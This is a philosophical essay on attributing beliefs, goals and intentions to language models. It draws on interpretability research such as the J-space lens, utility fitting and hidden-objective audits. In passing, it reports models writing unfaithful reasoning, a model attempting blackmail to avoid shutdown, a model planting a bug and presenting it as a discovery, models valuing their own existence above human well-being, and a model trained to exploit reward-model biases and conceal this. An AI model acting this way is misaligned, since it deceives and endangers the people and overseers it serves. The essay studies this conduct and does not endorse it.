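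Chalmers responds to the objection that propositional attitudes are the wrong framework for AI by arguing that it is hard to explain either people or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world. He accepts that an explanation in terms of the algorithm will often predict a system's output better. But such an explanation may be too complicated for people to follow, does not give the system's reasons, and can miss generalisations that hold across many cases. He also denies that a system's architecture must be built around beliefs for it to have them, and so in effect rejects the requirement that Ramsey and colleagues started from.

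Churchland attacked a similar defence in 1981 by imagining an alchemist. Alchemists held that spirits such as "mercury" gave metals their shine and made them melt. Faced with Lavoisier's chemistry, the alchemist replies that "ensouled by mercury" never meant that a spirit was present, only that a substance tends to reflect light, to melt when heated, and to combine with others in the same state. This makes the theory irrefutable but useless, because those tendencies do not sort substances as chemistry does. Churchland's target was functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects, but the parody is also a challenge to Chalmers. If even a thermostat has generalized attitudes, it is hard to imagine an experiment showing that a language model has none.

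Chalmers can answer that the alchemist kept his old categories and changed only their definitions, whereas he is prepared to give up the categories. This difference is real, but it helps him only if particular attributions can still fail, and they can. Testing a model on routes through a city can disprove the claim that it has a coherent street map, and testing it on negated sentences can disprove the claim that it has a single truth tag. The same standard applies to new categories. They are worth having if they sort a model's activations in a way that lets researchers accurately predict what interventions will do, as "mine" and "yours" did for the discs in Othello. If researchers go on revising until the categories that pass this test have almost nothing to do with belief and desire, Chalmers and Churchland will disagree only about what to call them.

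Eliminativists also need a better theory to replace the old one. Ramsey and colleagues emphasise that people stopped believing in witches when they found better explanations for the misfortunes they had blamed on witches. No such replacement is ready for language models. Matthew Kelly comes close to offering one in *Beyond Pattern Matching*. He thinks cognitive descriptions of language models fail because abilities that appear under one wording vanish under another, and he proposes calling the models systems of "representational compression". But he also rejects the descriptions "pattern matcher" and "collection of circuits", and he presents his own as a sketch of what a future theory must explain. He compares his position to that of Sadi Carnot, who worked out what any theory of heat engines had to account for before statistical mechanics existed.

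Even if that theory arrives and has no place for beliefs, it might apply only to language models. When people stopped explaining the wind by its anger, they did not conclude that people are never angry. Churchland counted such retreats against folk psychology, but we could equally see them as people learning where it applies, and it may not apply to language models either. The conditional that Ramsey and colleagues defended is about human memory, and they restricted it to networks that psychologists propose as models of human thinking. Most engineers who build language models do not claim that they model human thinking.

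Evidence from language models can therefore undermine the general inference from spread-out storage to the absence of separate states, because one counterexample is enough and it need not be human. But it cannot establish that people have no beliefs. Even if researchers found nothing like a belief in language models, an eliminativist about people would still have to show that human memory works in the same way, and Ramsey and colleagues did not try to show that it works like even their own networks.

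## Whether attributing beliefs to a language model repeats Jones's step

A researcher who explains a language model's answers by attributing beliefs to it seems to reason as Jones did. Jones noticed intelligent behaviour that his fellows could not explain, used something familiar as a model of its hidden cause, added a commentary that limited the analogy, and taught other people to apply the theory. Researchers have done something like each of these with language models, but they started from different materials and worked in a different order.

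Jones wanted to explain why people who sometimes "think out loud", as Sellars puts it, act just as sensibly when they are silent. A language model only produces text, but it often leaves steps unwritten, giving in one token an answer that takes a person several steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a person has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" without writing "spider". The unwritten step is like the part of the faucet repair that a person does without reading aloud, and researchers posit something inside the model to account for it.

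### Thinking on the page

Many models can also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model has written that the animal is a spider and that spiders have eight legs, we can explain the "8" without positing a hidden step. In later papers, Sellars gave overt thinking an even larger role in a simplified view called verbal behaviourism. On that view, to think that it will rain is primarily to say so aloud, candidly and to nobody in particular, and silent thought is a readiness to say it. A chain of thought fits this description only in part, because developers reward reasoning that leads to good answers, and a model may have learned to write whatever produces such answers, whether or not it is candid.

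Jones's posit is therefore needed wherever a model's written reasoning is incomplete or did not produce its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The figures may not hold for the several generations of models released since, but they show that fluent reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

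A model's description of its own working can also be false. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare this with choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the item they chose and then explain why they chose the substitute. Since people also describe themselves falsely, a model's false self-descriptions don't by themselves show that it has no thoughts.

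### Reading words that the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Claude for states like the thoughts that people can report if asked. They work at Anthropic, and most of their results are for Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the list of activations h that the model computes for some token t at a middle layer. A small change in h shifts h_final, the last layer's list, at t and at any later token t′. The rates of change form a table called a Jacobian, which Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts:

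J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for t′ at or after t.

Multiplying the activation h by J and applying the model's usual scoring step gives a ranked list of words. J is averaged over many texts because, in a single text, an activation may make "rugby" more likely for reasons peculiar to that text. The average picks out activations that tend to make the model write "rugby" sooner or later in many texts.

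Each word thus has its own direction in the activations, and Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. They can also swap the amounts of two directions. If a list of activations contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 of the "ant" direction, the swap leaves 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else.

With the prompt about spinning webs, "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, and after the exchange with "ant" the model answered "6". Gurnee and colleagues tried fifty prompts with an unwritten middle step. The exchange moved the matching answer to first place in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the middle steps took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers, so the model seems to use the middle step before it has the answer. This is evidence against the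 worry that the "spider" direction simply contains a little of "8". One exchange could also change the answers to several questions, as when the researchers replaced "France" with "China" and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Such exchanges were less reliable across a wider set of sixteen questions, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked poorly for number words.

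Most of what the activations contain lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues split the pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped one part or the other with the same part of a different item's pattern. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest, scaled to the same size.

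Some abilities did not depend on the J-space. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Outside Anthropic, Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weights model, and Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

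When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the strongest word directions at every token, over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model had written down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its activations.

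In another test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair. In 71 per cent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers suppressed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its remarks about a test thus depended on states that were active before it wrote them, much as Jones supposed that speech is the end of an inner process. Sometimes such states are active but the model never writes the corresponding words. Claude Opus 4.6 once failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" ranked high in its activations before it wrote anything about deception.

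### How far this is inner speech

These states have several features of the episodes Jones posited. They stand for things, they cause the model's behavior when it writes no reasoning, and the model can often put them into words. They can also follow one another like steps in a train of thought. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reached the top of the list first, then "42", and "49" only in the last layers.

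The likeness to speech comes partly from the method, however. The lens has one direction per token, so whatever it finds will look like words. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the middle layers contained the English word "big" as well as the Chinese answer. When they swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to the Chinese word for "long". This could mean that the model reasons partly in English, or that it has a state for bigness that the lens labels in English. Jones's theory is compatible with both, since his inner utterances resemble outer ones in meaning and need not be in anybody's language. In a commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues suggest that the real units may be concepts. The lens's vocabulary would split a general concept of dogs among "dog", "DOG" and "chien", and it has no word for a dog as the one doing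 something.

A list of words also lacks the structure of a thought. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to the judgement that spiders have eight legs or to the question whether they do. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they think the model may connect its concepts in ways the lens cannot show. Sellars raised a related difficulty early in the 1956 essay, against philosophers who based knowledge on sensing colour patches. He objected that people always know that something is the case, while a patch is only a thing. Similarly, someone who reads "spider" off the activations still has to show which of many possible beliefs it belongs to.

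The J-space also covers less than Jones's theory. Jones supposes that thoughts lie behind all intelligent conduct, but Claude can continue a Spanish passage without relying on the J-space to identify the language. Either some thoughts are elsewhere in the activations, or fluent writing needs fewer of them than Jones would expect. Dehaene and Naccache prefer the second explanation. They helped develop the theory that inspired the study, which holds that information becomes conscious in people when it enters a small shared workspace that many brain processes can read, while routine processing happens outside it. Butlin's group think the evidence is strong that Claude has a privileged set of representations, but not yet conclusive that these form one unified stream. Calling them inner speech would require such a stream. For now, the findings support positing only word-like states that supply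 unwritten steps and that the model can report.

### A borrowed vocabulary

Jones had to construct the concept of a thought to explain his fellows' behavior. Researchers are arguably taking a different step, because they already have the concept of belief and ask whether it also applies to a new kind of thing. They may then assume, without testing, that a language model has all the other features people associate with belief. Chalmers remarks that "belief" and "desire" have loaded connotations from the human case, and that "models" and "goals" are less loaded.

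On the other hand, Jones borrowed too. He took meaning and truth from the way people talked about utterances, and mainly added the idea that something with these properties goes on inside people. Scientists also often extend a whole theory to a new subject. Nineteenth-century physicists applied what they knew of waves in water and air to light. They assumed that light, like other waves, needed a medium, and they kept looking for one until experiments such as Michelson and Morley's in 1887 had undermined the assumption. Physicists still describe light as a wave, with a commentary that no longer mentions a medium.

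Borrowing has an advantage, because a borrowed concept has consequences that its user did not choose. The personality traits, for example, came with predictions from research on people, so they could fail a test. The danger is keeping features that nobody has tested. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this with the workspace theory they borrow by testing its main features one by one, and they say that Claude has no clear counterpart to the brain's specialised processors or the loops that connect them. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude lacks a body and a lasting memory of past conversations. Researchers can therefore repeat Jones's step with borrowed vocabulary, but where his commentary mostly removed the physical side of speech, theirs has to remove much of what people take for granted about one another.

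### What the training text already contains

A more serious problem is that language models learn from text by people who have explained one another's behavior by beliefs for thousands of years. In a novel, a character who believes it will rain usually takes an umbrella. A network that predicts such text well will produce writing that fits folk psychology, and the fit may show only that the network copied this pattern from the text. Jones's theory did not face this problem because his fellows acted intelligently before anyone explained their behavior by thoughts, so the theory's early success could not be due to its influence on them.

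Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model has beliefs and that it merely copies the way people talk about them. To use invented numbers, she expects coherent talk about its beliefs with probability 0.9 if it has beliefs and 0.8 if it merely copies. Observing such talk should raise her probability that the model has beliefs only from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. She needs results that copying alone would make unlikely. A result with probability 0.6 if the model has beliefs and 0.1 if it merely copies would raise her probability to about 0.86, although it is less likely to occur than coherent talk.

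By this standard, a model's reports of experience are weak evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space contents while Claude described its stream of consciousness, its writing stayed fluent but became flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when it described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they have not heard from in years. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that the J-space seems to support language about experience in general, whoever has the experience. A general skill at describing experience, learned from human authors, would produce this pattern.

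Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations is better evidence. Human writing includes how many legs a spider has, but not which activations represent spiders or what will happen if somebody alters them. A defender of the copying explanation can reply that she expects such states too, because a network has to work out the intermediate steps to copy the results of reasoning. This reply concedes most of what the posit claims, since a network that copies reasoning this way does carry out its steps. Children also learn to talk about beliefs from adults, and nobody concludes that children have no beliefs. Othello-GPT's board representation cannot come from human writing either, since its training data contained none, though representing a board is much less than having a belief.

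Copying from human writing is a greater problem for what models write about themselves. Jones checked Dick's reports against his behaviour, but language models can write "I think" before anyone has made such a comparison. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues came closer to Jones's method. They told the model that a thought might have been implanted in it, then added the direction for a single word, such as "lightning", to its activations while it read the question. In most trials the model named the added word, which it could not have copied from a human script. However, the researchers had written the start of the reply, including the claim to have detected a thought. The test therefore shows that the model can name such a state, but not that it would notice one unprompted.

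They also trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and other principles when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score on a set of cases in which an agent had faked a software bug fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing the directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Jones taught Dick to report thoughts that Dick already had, but training Haiku 4.5 to write reflections also changed the states that it could report.

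### Whose belief it is

Jones never has to ask whose thought he is positing, because each of his fellows has one body and, he assumes, one mind. Smolin and Wilder list three things a language model's belief might belong to, drawn from earlier work including that of Beckmann and Butlin (2026). These are the trained model, a single running conversation, and the model while it has a particular persona. Smolin and Wilder's experiment gave some support to the first two, but it did not compare personas.

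Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and answers every question about it, but a chatbot may answer consistently without having settled on an object. If the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its answers, in which case it was never thinking of a particular one. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues limits this conclusion slightly. "Soccer" was in the model's activations just before the model named it, and replacing it with "rugby" changed the answer. The model had therefore chosen a sport by then, but this does not show that a choice could last through twenty questions.

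A model playing a flat-earther will write that the earth is flat, and it seems more natural to attribute this belief to the character than to the model. Chalmers counts supposition as a separate attitude, as when someone supposes that it is raining to work out what would follow. Perhaps the model only supposes what its characters believe. On the role-play view, though, the helpful assistant that users normally meet is also a character, so its beliefs would be part of a performance too.

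Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that the assistant has a special position among the characters a model can play. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to play forty characters, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the token that opens the model's turn. They did not when it answered as Claude, and they never did in the base model, the version from before its training as an assistant. In another test, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and reported that the pain was gone. At that point the trained model's top-ranked words included "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the base model's included "pain" and "feels". These results suggest that the assistant's assessments can be active while the model reads, and that something of the assistant remains when it plays someone else. Shanahan could answer that the training has made one role habitual, and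 that "fictional" marks a departure from the habit. Even so, the network distinguishes the character's claims from its usual ones, which is evidence against attributing the flat-earther's belief to the trained model.

The beliefs may not all belong to the same thing. A belief that shows in almost every conversation is best attributed to the weights, and one that the model has only from a user's remark is best attributed to that conversation. These attributions don't compete, since they concern different propositions, and we should expect only the first belief to appear when a new conversation starts.

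### A commentary on "the model believes that p"

Given these differences, a careful theorist might attach a commentary like this one to "the model believes that p":

- The speaker must say whether the belief belongs to the weights, to one conversation or to a character, because this determines where she expects to find it again.
- As with people, the belief can be true or false, and it affects answers and decisions to which p is relevant, including some that played no part in her reasons for attributing it.
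- The model may fail to draw obvious consequences of p, or may lose track of p when the wording changes. Frequent failures count against the attribution.
- Nothing follows about whether the model feels anything or is aware of having the belief.
- If the model writes "I believe that p", this is evidence to the extent that its statements of that sort have agreed with its other behaviour or with the results of interventions.
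- It remains open whether the belief is one state or many, and whether its parts are arranged like those of a sentence.

In the Tylenol case, a theorist might say that the model believes the dose is dangerous. She would say the model holds this belief in this conversation, while its general knowledge that such doses are dangerous is in the weights. Finding "unsafe" among the activations supports her claim, but it does not show that this state affects the model's advice. To test that, she could replace "unsafe" with "safe" in the activations and see whether the model still warns the user. If it did, she would have to look for the belief elsewhere in the activations or find other grounds for attributing it.

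## Whether goals can be posited and checked as beliefs are

A researcher who says that a model believes 8,000 mg of Tylenol is a dangerous dose can look up whether it is. If she decodes a thousand beliefs from the activations, she can count how many are true, and if most were false she would suspect that she had decoded something else. She has no such set of correct answers to check goals against. If she says that the model wants the user to recover, the user's recovery doesn't confirm it, since people often get things they never wanted and miss things they did. Even in Othello, where researchers knew the colour of every disc after every move, the list of moves doesn't include whether a player was trying to win.

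She can still test whether the goals she attributes fit together and whether they affect what the model does. Both tests are less decisive for goals than for beliefs, because different combinations of belief and goal can lead to the same action.

### Two explanations of one recommendation

Suppose a model recommends screening a patient for kidney disease. Let p be its degree of belief that the patient is ill, and suppose it treats missing a sick patient as k times as bad as screening a healthy one. As in Smolin and Wilder's questions, screening is then the better choice when

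k · p/(1 − p) > 1.

Suppose one observer says that p, the model's probability of illness, is 0.4 and that k, the weight it gives to missing a case, is 3. The odds of illness are then two thirds, k times the odds is 2, and the model should recommend screening. Another observer says that p is 0.1 and k is 18. The odds are then one ninth, and the product is again 2. The first observer describes a model that thinks the disease fairly likely and is somewhat cautious, and the second describes one that thinks it unlikely but is extremely averse to missing a case. Both descriptions explain the recommendation equally well, and asking the model the same question repeatedly would not help to choose between them.

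A different choice can separate the two accounts. The researcher tells the model to collect as many points as it can, then offers it a bet on the same patient. The model wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one if he is not. These stakes replace k. With p at 0.4, the left side is 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67, so the model should accept. With p at 0.1, it is 4/9, or about 0.44, so the model should decline.

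The bet measures the model's degree of belief only if the model adopts the goal of collecting points. Smolin and Wilder could infer that belief from decisions because their instructions stated the stakes, which fixed the goal. To learn the model's own goals, a researcher has to hold its beliefs fixed while she varies what is on offer, but she cannot set beliefs as she can set stakes. If she tells the model that the patient is ill, it may doubt her. An observer can therefore always defend the goal he favours by changing the belief he pairs with it. If the model accepts the bet, he may say that it took the generous terms as a hint that the patient was ill. But each such change has further implications that the researcher can check. In this case, the model should also change its advice about screening after seeing the terms.

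A further problem is that a system may pursue one thing for the sake of another. A model that flatters its users may want to please them, or it may want high ratings and believe that pleased users give them. The two explanations predict the same behavior until someone tells the model that this user gives low ratings to flattery.

### What it takes to have a desire

The standard definitions of desire and belief refer to each other. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) takes them from Robert Stalnaker (1984). On his account, a person desires something if she is inclined to do what would tend to make it happen, supposing that her beliefs were true. She believes something if she is inclined to do what would tend to get her what she desires, supposing that this belief and all her others were true. Neither definition specifies what the other beliefs or desires are. An investigator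 therefore can't use the definition of desire to test for one desire alone. They have to ask whether the system's dispositions as a whole are those of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

Other definitions require more. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it seeming to be true, so a system that feels nothing would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can imagine an agent who acts purely from duty, without pleasure, but still wants to do what is right. Friedman and Duede describe a looser account that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply to language models. It lists eight typical features of desire, and a system desires if it has enough of them. Besides the disposition to act, they include believing that the thing is good, attending to information that bears on whether it has come about,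 and normally wanting what one needs to survive. A model can qualify more easily on this account, but there is also more room to disagree about whether a given model does, because the account doesn't set an exact number of features.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply three conditions from Jerry Fodor to language agents, which are programs that place a language model in a larger system with files for memories and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and filled with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each agent had a written backstory and a growing file of observations, and the program regularly passed the relevant entries to the model and asked it for a plan. One agent's backstory gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited each of them, asked what activities they would like, and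 worked the answers into its plans.

Fodor's conditions are that the states have content that can be true or false, that they have causal powers, and that the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. The sentence about the party is in English, so it has content. The program gives it to the model each time the model plans, so it affects what the agent does. Someone who knew the goal and what the agent had observed could predict much of its day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have beliefs and desires, and remark that their language of thought is English.

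Checking a goal of this kind is easy because the programmers wrote it down and told the model to plan for it. Anyone can open the file and read the goal, or delete the sentence and see whether the invitations stop. Reading the file shows what the agent is supposed to do, and watching the agent shows whether it does it, but neither shows what it would pursue with no instructions, or against them. People who worry about the goals of language models mostly mean goals that nobody wrote down. On whether models have such goals, Goldstein and Levinstein think that the way language models play games suggests rich plans of action, but their doubt about stability keeps them from calling the evidence decisive.

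### A number for every outcome

One way to look for unwritten goals is to ask a model to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 models, asked each model which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

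In this procedure, the model does not have to work out how to get a parrot, so a wrong belief about pet shops cannot affect its answer. But other beliefs still can, because the prompt asks the model to judge the state of the world that each description *implies*. How good it is to receive $5,000 depends on what else one believes, including whether one can spend it.

If a system's preferences are complete and free of cycles, an observer can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the system always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them. They contain a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Models do not answer with perfect regularity, so Mazeika and colleagues assumed that an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The chance that a model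 chooses x over y is then

Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ(s) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below s. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0.2 and −0.6, and variances of 0.32 each. The square root is 0.8, and the means of neighbouring outcomes are also 0.8 apart, so the model should choose the best outcome over the middle one, and the middle one over the worst, with probability Φ(1), about 84 per cent. An observer who has seen only these two comparisons can predict the third. The model should choose the best over the worst with probability Φ(2), about 98 per cent.

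Mazeika and colleagues tested the utilities they fitted to a model's choices by using them to predict its choices between pairs of outcomes they had held back. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and by default the researchers used only about 9,000 of them to fit the utilities. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. They report an accuracy of 92.0 per cent for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 per cent when they applied the same procedure to a program that answers at random. Accuracy generally rose with a model's general capability, and in the largest models fewer than one in a hundred of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle of preferences.

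Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility fitted to a lottery came closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, as economists expect of someone who maximises expected utility. Linear probes could also read the utilities from the activations. Their accuracy was near chance in a small model and close to that of the fitted utilities in a model with 70 billion weights. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of the values are shocking, since some models place their own existence above human well-being.

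The comparison with a random program rules out only the possibility that GPT-4o's answers are noise, and hardly anyone thought they were. A more serious rival explanation is that the model copies human writing. People rarely write that they would sooner have a mug than $5,000, so a model that merely copied them would also give answers that fit a single scale. A probe that recovered the scale would show that the model keeps track of how good outcomes are, but a model might do that only to predict what people will write. Neither the fit nor the probe would show that the scale guides what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues say they mainly use stated preferences, which people report when asked, rather than revealed preferences, which observers infer from what people do. Han and colleagues found that models' descriptions of their own personalities fitted together well but failed to predict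 how the models behaved, and a stated preference may be closer to a self-description than to a choice.

The preferences may also change with the way the question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to survey-style tests of preference shifted a great deal with the format of the question. They warned that experiments with a narrow design can give a misleading picture of what a model values. A forced choice could have this effect, because it gives the model no option for indifference. If small features of the wording decide the answer when a model is indifferent, its answers may be consistent within each wording but imply different preferences from one wording to the next. The 92 per cent figure measures how well the utilities extend to new pairs of outcomes. Showing that they also extend to new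 ways of asking would take a comparison across formats, like Smolin and Wilder's across framings. Smolin and Wilder's strong models passed that test for degrees of belief, at least on three subjects.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers have found somewhat clearer evidence of goals by looking at what a model is about to do. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, so it had not left the rhyme until the end. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", which does not rhyme. The active feature therefore influenced both the last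 word and the words leading up to it.

In *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether states like this are intentions. He also explains his argument in an interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*. An intention is more definite than a desire. Someone can want both to eat a chocolate cake and to lose weight, but if she intends to eat the cake, she has decided to eat it. Williams draws largely on the philosopher Michael Bratman and tests the models' states against five features of human intentions.

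The first feature of intentions is their directive function. A man who believes there is beer in the fridge should give up the belief if there is none, whereas a man who intends to put beer in the fridge should change what is in the fridge. The second is their range in time, since people can intend to snap their fingers now or to retire in thirty years. The third is abstraction, as when someone intends to find a well-paid job without having decided which. The fourth is commitment, and the fifth is planning, in which intentions lead to further intentions about the means and exclude conflicting ones.

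Besides the rhyme features, Williams considers function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues discovered (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2024). If a prompt contains pairs such as "big, small" and "young, old", a few components of the network pass on a list of numbers that represents the task of giving opposites. If researchers extract this list and add it to the activations while the model reads the single word "common", the model answers "rare".

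Both candidates do fairly well on time and abstraction, although the time is only about ten tokens. The couplet is also evidence of planning, because a feature for the required rhyme activates features for words that fit it, much as an end leads a person to consider means. Function vectors may be less abstract than this suggests. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found them nearly at right angles. The vector that produces a task in one format may therefore have little in common with the vector that produces it in another, whereas a person who intends to name a word's opposite has the same intention in both formats. Opiełka and colleagues also found other vectors, which they call concept vectors, that are more stable across formats.

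Whether the states have a directive function depends on what a function is. If a function is just a causal role, suppressing "rabbit" and seeing the line change is enough to establish it. Some philosophers also require a history of selection. On their view, a heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept its owner's ancestors alive. In its initial training, a language model only predicts the next token of existing text and writes nothing itself. A state that directs its writing would then be a by-product of prediction, and might have no directive function in this sense. Later training does reward models for what they write, so the same state might have a directive function in a chatbot but not in the network that developers trained further to make it.

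The states are least like intentions when it comes to commitment. At the end of the first line, features for "habit" and "grab it" were active alongside "rabbit", and all of them seemed to affect the words that followed. By contrast, a person who intends to meet a friend for lunch does not also intend to be on a plane at noon. The features only make some words more probable, and the program picks words at random according to those probabilities, so a second run on the same prompt might well end in "habit". Williams says that the features *bias* the model towards an outcome but do not commit it to one, and he suspects that this is typical of networks that keep many features active at once. He concludes that the states are like intentions in some respects and unlike them in others, and that a plain yes or no would be less informative.

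Friedman and Duede object that people often keep a backup plan in mind. A traveller who intends to catch the last train may choose a restaurant near a taxi rank in case she misses it. The backup plan affects how she carries out the first, but she still intends to catch the train. Similarly, a model may have settled on "rabbit" while writing a line that would also allow "habit". Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't tell whether this is the right account of Claude by examining one state in isolation, and would have to see what the model does in varied circumstances.

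This is a good reply to an argument from the mere presence of alternatives, but it does not explain the role of chance. The traveller takes the taxi because she has missed the train. She does not take it one time in five when nothing has gone wrong. To defend the analogy, one would have to show that the model treats "rabbit" as the plan and "habit" as the fallback. A researcher could, for example, make "rabbit" unsuitable halfway through the line, then make it suitable again, and see whether the model returns to it. A model may also become committed through the words it has already written. Each one narrows the endings that would make sense, so by the last word the sentence may allow only "rabbit", whatever the features allowed at the start.

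A couplet gives a model little to deliberate about, but the agents people now use reason at length before they act. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports measurements of which action an agent favoured at successive points in its reasoning. The favoured action changed 6.0 times on average before settling on the one the agent finally took. It typically settled around the middle of the reasoning, so much of the reasoning came after the decision. In a sample of 1,004 decisions, 68 per cent of the sentences before that point were about reading the situation, compared with 29 per cent of those after it.

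The stability after the moment of commitment is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers identified that moment in retrospect, as the point after which the favourite no longer changed. So although the pattern resembles a person weighing up the options, deciding, and then working out the details, it may not show an intention. An intention, in Bratman's account, resists reconsideration, while a preference can last simply because nothing challenges it. To tell the difference, researchers could interrupt the reasoning at the same late point with a slight reason to do something else. An agent that had formed an intention should carry on, although it should still change course for a strong reason.

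### Looking for a goal that somebody put there

Researchers can get around the lack of a known answer by training a goal into a model themselves and asking other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The goal was to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it is unsuitable. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to avoid revealing its objective when asked.

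The intended explanation is that the model wants whatever reward models score highly and believes that they score chocolate highly. The recipes alone would also fit a model that wanted people to eat chocolate. The five remaining biases, which the model knew only from the documents, help to separate these explanations. If training had produced only 47 separate habits, the model would have had no reason to exploit the other five, but it did. This is the same kind of evidence as the bet on the kidney patient, where one combination of belief and goal predicts something that its rivals do not. The results do not exclude every rival. The model might be imitating the sort of AI system that it took the documents to be about, and that imitation would also extend to new biases.

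Marks and colleagues then asked four teams, who did not know the objective or how the training had gone, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers, and did not identify the objective. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, the kind of second network that researchers used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

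The result shows that outsiders can identify a hidden goal and describe it in words close to those of the people who put it there. It is less clear whether it shows that they can read a goal from a model's internals. The teams that had the weights also had the training data, so we cannot tell which of the two explains the difference in success. Finding the documents about reward models reveals what the model was taught, which is different from reading the goal in its internals. In a separate part of the study, researchers who already knew the objective compared techniques for uncovering it. One that worked was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned to conceal its objective when it spoke as the assistant, but revealed it more readily when it wrote as someone else.

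One model with one objective is also a small sample. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extends the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a particular country. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behaviour. The researchers replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it different sets of tools to see which helped it most.

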